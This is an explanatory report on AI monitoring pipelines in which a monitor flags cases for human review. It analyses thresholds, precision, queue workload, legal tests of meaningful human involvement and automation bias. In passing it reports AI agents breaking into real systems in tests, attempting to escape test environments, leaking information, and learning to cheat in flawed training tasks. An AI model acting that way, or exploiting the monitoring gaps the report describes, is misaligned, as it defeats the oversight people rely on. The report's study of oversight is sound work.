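# When an AI monitor's flag becomes the real decision in human-reviewed oversight

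## How an AI monitor and a human reviewer share a decision

Human-reviewed monitoring is a common way to oversee AI systems and the people who use them. An AI monitor reads outputs, conversations or the activity of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running code) and scores each one for signs of a problem. When a score passes a set level, the monitor flags the case as needing attention. A human reviewer is then formally responsible for deciding what happens to it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting concerning behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review.

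*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when the risks call for it. An AI monitor takes over nearly all of the monitoring, while the person keeps the power to intervene. The paper adds that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. A reviewer may formally have full control and still get most of their understanding of a case from the monitor.

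Three areas of AI safety use this arrangement. Scalable oversight methods let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with AI help, as when a second model points a person to suspected errors in a long program. Incident triage sorts possible incidents, such as a user seeking help with a weapon or an agent probing a network without authorization, by whether they need action. In automated alignment research, AI agents propose, run and often check experiments on making AI systems safe. Triage needs a monitor because there are too many cases for people to review, scalable oversight needs one because the material is too hard for the reviewer to judge alone, and automated alignment research needs one for both reasons. For example, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate the volume from company figures at 50 to 100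 million transcripts of agent activity a week on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### From session to flag

A monitor or reviewer can judge a case only if the system captures it. Engineers and managers decide what the company records and which traffic the monitor reads, usually long before any particular case exists, and neither the monitor nor the reviewer can catch what those decisions leave out. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk evaluations of its models in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It acknowledged this after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests at outside organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a simpler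 failure, in which a software setting meant for internal use turned off logging as well as blocking. A model that Anthropic later ran over the affected chats marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Until then, a reviewer could have found them only by going back to the raw text.

Suppose intake works perfectly and a company takes in 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, which is the share of sessions that are harmful, is then 1 in 10,000.

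The monitor now scores every session. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's monitors for user traffic are themselves Claude models, prompted or specially trained as classifiers. Each one checks for a particular kind of violation, and several can run on the same conversation. Nobody formally decides a case at this point, but whoever writes a classifier's prompt or picks its training examples strongly influences what will count as a problem.

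The monitor flags a session only if its score passes a threshold, which the operator sets once for all sessions. Suppose that at this threshold the monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,080 | about 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

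The 1,000 or so harmless sessions with a flag are false alarms, and the 20 harmful ones without a flag are missed cases. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 out of 1,080, or about 7%. That looks poor for a monitor that catches four harmful sessions in five and errs on only one harmless session in a thousand. The cause is the base rate, as the general formula makes clear:

precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

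With the numbers above, precision is 0.00008 ÷ (0.00008 + 0.0009999), or 7.4%. The same monitor would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the sessions are harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about published scores. Benchmarks contain far more misuse than any real deployment, so a score that depends on precision reveals little about how the monitor will perform in use.

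When a monitor looks for serious sabotage, its false alarms can far outnumber its real catches. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a monitor for its staff's coding agents that caught 91% of 187 synthetic records of subtle attacks. On real traffic it raised around 10,000 flags a week, but neither the monitors nor the employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage the company was looking for. Some of those flags may have pointed to lesser problems.

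An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold. In the example, a stricter setting might catch 50 harmful sessions and wrongly flag 0.01% of the harmless ones. The queue would shrink to about 150 cases and precision would rise to a third, but the number of missed cases would rise from 20 to 50. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measures a similar tradeoff for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, used to catch AI agents at the moment they leak information. At its ordinary threshold, 24% of the probe's flags were real leaks. A much stricter threshold flagged 0.1% of calls in the episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught only 21% of the leaking calls.

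A threshold can also flag far more than intended. In the same paper, a threshold set on training episodes to flag about 5% of refusing episodes flagged 29% of them in new data. Sometimes no threshold gives the false-alarm rate an operator wants. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that a monitor has a limited number of possible scores, and that some harmless sessions may get the highest one. If a monitor that scores from 1 to 10 gives a 10 to 0.2% of harmless sessions, even its strictest threshold produces about 2,000 false alarms per million harmless sessions. A company with enough reviewers for only half that number has to reduce the flags some other way.

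### From flag to outcome

The flags form a queue. At ten minutes a case, one reviewer would need 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks, to get through the 1,080 flags in the example. When reviewers don't have time to read every flag, the choice of what to read first determines which cases a person ever considers.

In Anthropic's February pipeline, AI made most of the choices about what the human reviewer saw. A second model threw out flags that looked like common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had tested the monitor that raised the flags but not the model that discarded some of them. By August, according to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitors were flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people were reading about 50. That is one in 2,000, compared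 with one in 500 in February, though the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same traffic. Anthropic had still not extensively evaluated the summarising or the human review.

When a case reaches the reviewer, it comes as a file that might hold the flagged passage, the score, the monitor's stated reason, a summary of the session and some history of the account or agent. The reviewer then makes the formal decision to uphold or dismiss the flag. A perfect reviewer would uphold the flags on the 80 harmful sessions among the 1,080 flagged and dismiss the rest. A reviewer who dismissed everything unread would be right about 93% of the time but would let all 80 harmful sessions through. One who upheld everything would catch those 80 but also act against 1,000 harmless sessions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it,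 makes reviewers more likely to uphold flags, while a long run of false alarms can make them more likely to dismiss them.

Reviewers sometimes change the outcome by overruling a monitor, and they can be wrong to. Anthropic uses automated checks on its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, because a badly built task can teach a model to cheat. In spring 2026 it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for various faults. A person had to rule on each flagged environment. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long.

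A ruling can lead to a warning, a ban, a halt to an agent's run, or no action. In some pipelines, the action comes before the ruling. X's *DSA Transparency Report* explains that some content flagged by the social network's models goes to human reviewers before any action, while other flagged content is acted on automatically, depending on how accurate the model has been. In August 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the attempt, ends the task and only then alerts a person, who can investigate and perhaps restart the task.

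In other cases, a person must act first, and the harm comes from the delay. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run did not end until two and a half hours after that. An agent can do a lot in that time, and a correct decision by the reviewer does not undo what the agent has already done.

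How disruptive a flag is therefore depends on what it triggers. In tests of the leak-catching probe, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag at the ordinary threshold. If each flag only sends one call to a reviewer, the workload can be planned for, but if each flag halts the agent, more than half of all episodes stop. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* accordingly recommends a stricter threshold for halting, so the choice of action also changes which cases get flagged.

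The person affected by a decision may appeal it. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in nine succeeded, but less than 0.4% of all bans were overturned. The published totals do not separate bans that began with an AI monitor's flag from the others. People who never appealed may also have been banned wrongly, so the percentage of bans overturned is not an error rate.

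Because nobody appeals a missed case, the 20 harmful sessions in the example can come to light only through an outside report or an audit, a later check on how the pipeline has been working. Audits are part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look at patterns across many cases and then retrain the system or redesign the task. An audit has to include unflagged sessions to find any of the 20, and if it samples them at random, auditors will check about 50,000 on average for each harmful one they find.

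### Which part of the pipeline fixes the outcome?

The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor for its own institutions, doubts that the human reviewer always makes the decision, even when that is the reviewer's formal role. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists as a flawed assumption the belief that no automated decision-making takes place so long as a human supervises the system. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

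The monitor's score and the operator's threshold determined the outcome of the 998,920 unflagged sessions, with no reviewer involved. It is harder to tell what decided the 1,080 flagged sessions. A named person was supposed to decide each one, but a filter may have discarded the flag, the summary may have left out the one fact that would have changed the reviewer's mind, or an automatic block may have made the ruling irrelevant. Or the reviewer may have read the whole file carefully and reached a judgement that owed little to the score. The log of that careful review can look exactly like the log of a reviewer who glanced at the flag and clicked to confirm it, with the same name, the same verdict and perhaps the same ten minutes. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the reviewer would have done if the flag had been wrong.

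## What it means for a flag to be decisive in practice

Consumer credit raised this question before AI monitoring did. A lender receives a score from an outside company, then formally makes its own decision about the loan. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that the score can itself be the decision. The judgment, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case, is the clearest legal statement that an automated output can decide a case for which someone else is formally responsible.

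### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the estimates to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. Nathan Genicot reports in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96%, and outlined its methods in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it would not disclose which factors went into the score or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the actual contract decisions.

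An operator could defend an AI monitor in the same way. After the regional data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. It makes exceptions when a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

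The Wiesbaden court's question concerned a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. The court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU relied on that factual finding and held that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22, even though the bank acts later.

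The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not restrict SCHUFA. OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the score's logic, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could perhaps demand an explanation from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't have that information. A user who loses an account over a monitor's flag could end up in a similar position if the reviewer who signed the ban can only repeat the flag's contents.

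The other party in SCHUFA was a company, and the judgment does not discuss how any individual bank employee used the score. A paper published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, concludes from the judgment that Article 22 applies when a decision depends mainly on the score, even if a person makes the final decision.

The CJEU's ruling did not put a number on "almost all cases", and its finding covers only insufficient scores. The bank may still have had plenty to decide when a score was good, so an output can be decisive in one direction but not the other. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) regards SCHUFA as a clear-cut case because the evidence showed that the bank exercised no discretion. Palmiotto expects courts to find a "determining role" harder to identify in other cases.

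Genicot points to another difficulty with the Court's reasoning, which is that the same score can be a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another weighs it with other factors. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how a customer will use the score. This makes compliance awkward, but it seems to describe correctly who decides. Flags from the same AI monitor can determine the outcome at one company and only assist reviewers at another, so a test for whether a flag is decisive has to cover the whole pipeline, not just the model.

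### How regulators recognise a human decision

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person was meaningfully involved in it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is the most detailed attempt by a regulator to work out what that requires. The authority asks whether reviewers can consider everything relevant, including facts the algorithm lacks. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. A reviewer who may look only at the clock-in times cannot correct the algorithm's mistake.

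Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, enough time for each case, and the power to overrule the algorithm. The authority adds that they must actually use that power when necessary. It describes a manager who formally has the final say and sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system.

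If a person only checks an algorithm's finished output, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, considers the decision essentially already made, though a thorough analysis at that point can still be meaningful. Human-reviewed monitoring usually works this way, so whether the review is meaningful depends heavily on how thorough the analysis is. To assess this, the authority suggests counting how often reviewers reject an output and planting errors for them to catch. It announced finished guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI*.

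The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied a similar test to recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* distinguishes a person who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate from one who can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

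Its case study shows how both accounts could seem true. A tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager has been trained to review every score. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the regulator's view, the red candidates received solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button each time. The same manager gave the green candidates a real review, and an average over all candidates would hide that difference.

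The regulator also rejects the argument that people were involved because they designed the scoring. They did that work long before any candidate applied, so it cannot alter a particular outcome. By the same reasoning, choosing a monitor's threshold does not count as reviewing the cases that score above it.

These criteria mostly concern whether a reviewer is able to decide, but a reviewer with ample time, good training and full authority can still confirm every flag. Even the evidence about the glancing manager doesn't show whether careful reading would have led to the same rejections. If it would have, the glance still wouldn't count as a meaningful review, but the score may have made little difference to the outcome.

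### Where the law stands in late 2026

The UK has now put the regulators' test into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Employers may still choose to automate a decision fully, but they must then apply the safeguards in Article 22C. They may not avoid those safeguards by having someone click to approve an automated rejection.

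Article 22 and the SCHUFA reading of it still apply in the EU, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. A position paper from SP ČR (2026), the Czech confederation of industry, welcomes the plan to replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of grounds on which they are allowed. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, objects that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions.

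Member states have been more cautious than the Commission. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise text that keeps the prohibition but would make the contract exception easier to use. A company would not have to show that only a fully automated process could make the decision. Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations on a final text could not begin then because the European Parliament had not adopted its own position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In mid-November, Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as proposals.

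The disputed changes concern when a solely automated decision is lawful, not how to recognise one. Data protection law also covers only people, so it may protect a user who loses an account over a flag, but not a halted AI agent or a discarded research result. A test for all these pipelines needs a more general basis.

### A causal definition

That basis can be the difference a flag makes. Take one case and imagine it going through the pipeline twice, identical in every respect except that the monitor flags it once and not the other time. The flag's influence is the change in the probability that the operator acts:

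influence = P(action, if the case is flagged) − P(action, if the same case is not flagged)

Influence is 1 when the operator acts if and only if the monitor flags the case, and 0 when the flag doesn't affect whether the operator acts.

The comparison has to be between reviewers' decisions on the same cases with and without the flag, because flagged cases usually look worse than unflagged ones even when the flag is hidden. Suppose reviewers act on 90% of the flagged cases they read and 2% of the unflagged cases they read. If they would still have acted on 85% of the flagged cases with every trace of the flag removed, then the flag adds only 5 percentage points to how often they act once they are reading a case. The rest of the 88-point gap comes from the content of the cases.

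This also shows a weakness in relying on the SCHUFA finding alone. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a poor score might be following the score, or it might have separate records that would lead it to refuse the same people. Either explanation fits the phrase "in almost all cases", but only the first fits "draws strongly".

A flag can determine which cases a person sees, and it can settle what happens to the cases they do see. Operators sometimes excuse one kind of influence by pointing out that the flag has little of the other. From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised the riskier groups more closely. As Palmiotto recounts, the Home Office defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool before a court could consider that defence.

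Dutch officials are more lenient about letting automated systems select cases than about letting them decide cases. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that public bodies don't need specific legislation to use automated risk selection to choose cases for human review. The Dutch government specifies that the person may face consequences only after meaningful human intervention. The authority also requires a check for discrimination before the system is used and periodically afterwards, since a selection can be unfair even if every later review is careful.

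When people review only the cases a monitor flags, the monitor's output also settles the cases it doesn't flag. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, is designed this way. If the automated check finds no match in the databases or risk rules, the system issues the authorisation. If it finds a match, the application goes to an official. The official can therefore correct a wrong match but not a wrong clearance. Most AI monitors also send only flagged cases to a reviewer.

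A little algebra separates the two powers. Let s₁ be the chance that a reviewer sees a case if the monitor flags it, and s₀ the chance if it doesn't. Let a₁ be the chance that the reviewer acts on the case after seeing it with a flag, and a₀ the chance after seeing it without one. If the operator acts only after review, influence is s₁a₁ − s₀a₀, which can be rewritten as:

influence = (s₁ − s₀) × a₀ + s₁ × (a₁ − a₀)

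The first term in the sum comes from bringing the case to a reviewer who would have acted on it anyway, and the second comes from changing what the reviewer does. Suppose two pipelines send every flagged case to a reviewer and also audit one unflagged case in a thousand. Reviewers in both act on 97% of flagged cases, but without the flag they would have acted on 90% of those cases in one pipeline and only 10% in the other.

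| | Reviewers who would mostly have acted anyway | Reviewers who would mostly not have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Action on flagged cases seen | 97% | 97% |
| Action on the same cases seen without a flag | 90% | 10% |
| Influence from selecting the case | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Influence from settling the case | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Total influence | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The total is the same in both columns, so a high total does not prove that the monitor has taken over the reviewer's job. In the left-hand pipeline, the monitor mostly found cases that reviewers would have acted on anyway.

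A flag can have a large settling effect even when the reviewer checks it properly. For example, a monitor might point to one faulty line in a program of 10,000 lines. The reviewer would have missed the fault without the flag but can confirm it within a minute of being told where to look. The flag changes the outcome by supplying evidence that the reviewer then checks. A reviewer who confirmed the flag without looking at the line would produce the same figures. The difference between the two reviewers lies in what each would have done if the monitor had flagged a line that was fine.

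### Error sensitivity

Reviewers who are really deciding should overturn wrong flags more often than right ones. Error sensitivity is the size of that difference:

error sensitivity = P(overturn, if the flag is wrong) − P(overturn, if the flag is right)

The score is 1 when reviewers overturn every wrong flag and no right ones, and 0 when they overturn wrong and right flags at the same rate. A reviewer who upholds every flag, dismisses every flag or tosses a coin scores 0, because those decisions don't depend on whether the flag is right. A negative score means reviewers overturn right flags more often than wrong ones.

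The override rate, the share of all flags that reviewers overturn, is much easier to collect but much less informative. Suppose two pipelines each raise 1,000 flags and reviewers overturn 30 in each, an override rate of 3%. In Pipeline A, 30 flags are wrong, and those are the ones reviewers overturn. In Pipeline B, 200 flags are wrong, and reviewers overturn 30 flags at random, so on average they overturn 6 wrong flags and 24 right ones.

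| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong flags overturned | 30 of 30 | 6 of 200 |
| Right flags overturned | 0 of 970 | 24 of 800 |
| Error sensitivity | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong flags upheld | 0 | 194 |

Both logs show a person agreeing with the monitor 97% of the time, but only in Pipeline A does that agreement depend on whether the flags are right. Review in Pipeline B did not make the flags more accurate, since 80% were correct when they arrived and 80% of those upheld were correct. It also overturned 24 correct flags.

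The link between the two measures explains how this can happen. Since the share of wrong flags is 1 − precision:

override rate = P(overturn, if the flag is right) + (1 − precision) × error sensitivity

This gives 0 + 0.03 × 1 for Pipeline A and 0.03 + 0.20 × 0 for Pipeline B, so both have an override rate of 3%. A low override rate can therefore mean a precise monitor with an attentive reviewer, or a mediocre monitor with an inattentive one. A high rate doesn't guarantee that the reviewer is attentive either, since a reviewer who decided by coin toss would override about 50% of flags.

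The override rate becomes more useful once someone has measured precision independently. Even if all 30 flags overturned in Pipeline B were wrong, reviewers caught only 30 of the 200 wrong flags, so error sensitivity was at most 15%. An override rate of 3% would be alarming for the monitor in the earlier example, which had 7% precision. About 93% of its flags are wrong, so reviewers would be upholding at least 96 of every 100 wrong flags.

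Measuring error sensitivity requires a standard of correctness independent of the reviewer's verdicts. If an operator counts a flag as wrong whenever a reviewer overturns it, any reviewer who overturns even one flag gets a perfect score of 1. Some questions, such as whether a piece of code contains a particular fault, have an independent answer. Experts may disagree about others, such as whether a conversation is suspicious enough to act on, and then the measure is only as good as the panel or rule that settles the disagreement.

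An average can also mislead, as the recruitment case suggests. Suppose 100 flags are wrong, half of them obviously and half subtly. Reviewers overturn all 50 obviously wrong flags, none of the subtly wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Error sensitivity is 0.5, but this average hides that reviewers have full control over obvious errors and none over subtle ones, which may well be more dangerous.

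A flag is decisive in practice when reviewers uphold nearly all flags and would uphold nearly all the wrong ones too. Pipeline A meets only the first condition, so its flags match the outcomes without determining them. The coin-tossing reviewer meets neither condition, and the outcome depends on chance. Pipeline B meets both, because its reviewers ratify flags, with a little random noise. What counts as "nearly all" is a judgement, and the threshold should probably be stricter where a wrong action is hard to reverse.

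### Is following a reliable adviser still deciding?

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) studies a similar arrangement between managers and their staff. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, the manager has the right to choose among projects, and both the manager and a subordinate can make an effort to learn which is best. If the manager learns the answer, the manager chooses. If only the subordinate does, the manager approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and their interests are close enough. The manager keeps formal authority throughout, but the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the manager becomes informed and e is the probability that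 the subordinate does.

A monitor's flag resembles the subordinate's proposal, although a monitor need not have a career or interests of its own. The reviewer has the right to overturn the flag in Pipelines A and B, but has real authority only in Pipeline A.

It can be objected that ratification is not a failure, since the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model is behaving sensibly. The value of the manager's own research is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the chance that the subordinate's favourite project is also the best one for the manager. If αe rises from 0.5 to 0.95, that value falls to a tenth of what it was. People defer to doctors, accountants and navigators for the same reason, and it would be odd to say that a patient who takes a good doctor's advice has not decided to have the operation. By the same argument, a reviewer who trusts a good monitor is still making the decision.

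The objection is partly right. Suppose 990 of 1,000 flags are correct. A reviewer overturns half of the 10 wrong flags but also 2% of the right ones, which is about 20. Error sensitivity is 0.48, so this reviewer is exercising some judgement. But review leaves about 25 mistakes, whereas upholding every flag would leave 10. If all mistakes are equally bad, upholding every flag is better. If acting on a wrong flag is five times as bad as dismissing a right one, review comes out slightly ahead. Error sensitivity measures whether the reviewer's verdict responds to errors, and a more responsive process does not always produce better results.

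Still, a reviewer can trust a monitor and notice when it is wrong, just as a patient who trusts a good doctor will usually notice if the doctor has picked up someone else's file. Reviewers in Pipeline A agree with the monitor 97% of the time and lose no control by doing so. But the objection defends a reviewer who would accept the monitor's flag even when it was clearly wrong.

Even that reviewer might be carrying out a real decision made at another level. A company could study a monitor's mistakes, openly choose to act on every flag, and keep checking that the monitor performs as well as before. Someone has then decided to rely on the monitor and can reverse that choice. But nobody has decided the individual cases, so it would be false to name a reviewer as the decision-maker in each one. UK law already provides for this arrangement through the option to automate fully and apply the safeguards.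 In de facto delegation, by contrast, the decision passes to the monitor without anyone authorising it.

The override rate in Pipeline B would stay at 3% even if the monitor got worse, so it can't support a claim by the reviewers that they trust the monitor because it is good. If the number of wrong flags rose from 200 to 500, they would still overturn about 30 flags at random. In Pipeline A, 500 wrong flags would push the override rate to 50%, and somebody would presumably ask what had happened to the monitor.

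## How control passes from the reviewer to the monitor

The reviewers in Pipeline B, who overturned 30 of 1,000 flags at random, could be diligent and well trained. Reviewers can lose control of the decision because of how the pipeline is designed or staffed, or how the company assigns blame. They can also lose it through sound reasoning, because a careful reviewer with a good monitor may be right never to overturn a flag.

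### Selection

When reviewers see only flagged cases, the monitor's threshold determines what happens to all the others, however skilled the reviewers are. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions, even a perfect reviewer can act on at most 80% of them.

Some organisations have a person look at every case and use AI only to flag the suspicious ones. Breast cancer screening often works this way, so it can show how a missing flag affects a reviewer who still has to look at the case. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, use the term omission errors for problems that people overlook because the system didn't flag them. Commission errors happen when people follow wrong output.

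In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader did worse with the AI, catching 39% instead of 71%. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, the median reader did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

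Ten readers is a small sample, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate. The researchers urge caution, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms, which is plausible because readers can check the spot a prompt marks but have no specific place to check when a prompt is missing.

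Telling reviewers not to read a missing flag as an all-clear doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute breathing failure. An AI scored the likelihood of three possible causes, each with its own treatment. For one group, the AI withheld the scores most likely to mislead and showed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that the message didn't mean the condition was absent. They still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% for clinicians working without AI.

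An AI's threshold for flagging an exam can also shift the reader's. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of 758 exams when they read without AI and 46% when they read with it, which was closer to the AI's own rate of 36%. With AI, they caught 78% of cancers instead of 84%, but correctly cleared 85% of healthy cases instead of 67%. Half of the exams showed cancer, so the overall share of correct readings rose from 75% to 81% as the AI gained influence.

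Closing unflagged cases without reading them can be good policy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through Germany's screening programme, in which radiologists could choose to use an AI system. In the AI-supported group, the system tagged 154,891 exams as normal. Radiologists still read those exams and found 20 of the whole group's 1,679 cancers in them. The researchers also modelled a programme that closed every exam tagged normal without a reader. It would still have detected 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI and called back 15% fewer women for further tests.

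That policy is defensible because radiologists also read the exams tagged normal, so the researchers could estimate that closing those exams unread would have missed about 1% of the cancers found. An operator that never opens unflagged sessions can't estimate what its monitor misses.

### Framing

The reviewer usually reads the monitor's severity label, summary and chosen excerpts before forming a view, and these can mislead even if every word is accurate.

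If 2% of the lines in harmless sessions look suspicious out of context, a harmless session of 400 lines contains about eight such lines. A monitor that quotes the worst three can therefore produce an alarming file for almost any long session. A reviewer who sees only that file lacks the context that would show the flag to be wrong, which puts an upper limit on their error sensitivity however carefully they read.

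The label and summary can also anchor the reviewer's judgement. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review from the French data protection authority's research lab, describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues. The researchers gave doctors advice from humans, labelled some of it as coming from an AI, and asked them to make diagnoses. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but both good and bad advice affected their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests that they may have followed the advice because they hadn't yet made up their own minds, not because they deferred to machines.

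If Barot is right, people who commit to an answer first should be harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct first estimate for the AI's wrong one. That figure understates the influence of wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured people's accuracy in reading X-rays before and after AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall.

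These losses are smaller than those in the experiments described later in this section, in which people saw the advice before giving any answer. The tasks and participants differ too much to attribute the gap to the order alone. But review queues usually put the monitor's verdict at the top of the file, which is probably worse than showing it after the reviewer has given an initial answer.

### Workload

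The time available for each flag follows from the length of the queue and the hours that the operator pays for:

minutes per flag = 60 × number of reviewers × weekly reading hours per reviewer ÷ flags per week

If the 1,080 flags from the million-session example are one week's queue, two reviewers who each read for 30 hours that week have an average of 3.3 minutes per flag. If a careful reading takes ten minutes and a glance takes half a minute, they can read about 30% of the flags carefully and must glance at the rest.

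This limits error sensitivity. Suppose careful reading has an error sensitivity of 0.8 and glancing has none. If the reviewers can't tell in advance which flags deserve a careful reading, their average error sensitivity is about 0.24. If the queue doubles and the staff stays the same, the share of flags read carefully falls to 12% and the average to 0.10. The reviewers' control therefore falls by more than half, because glances take up more of their time.

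The largest AI companies have too many flags for reviewers to read each one carefully. By August, Anthropic's monitors were flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put people with relevant expertise in a similar position. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers ran the workshops to improve the design of oversight tools, so the results don't show how many grading errors got through.

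Small differences in effort also affect whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Many review tools could easily have this problem, for instance if upholding a flag takes one click but dismissing it requires a written reason.

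The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Barot cites research in which people with very little time to deliberate followed the algorithm closely. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure left the rate of wrongly abandoned judgements at about 7% but made the resulting estimates worse. Kazim and Tomlinson report that a heavy mental load can make people rely on a system even when they don't trust it much. They also cite work suggesting that too light a load has a similar effect, because people stop paying attention. Hiring more reviewers might therefore not help if each spends the day on an easy, monotonous queue.

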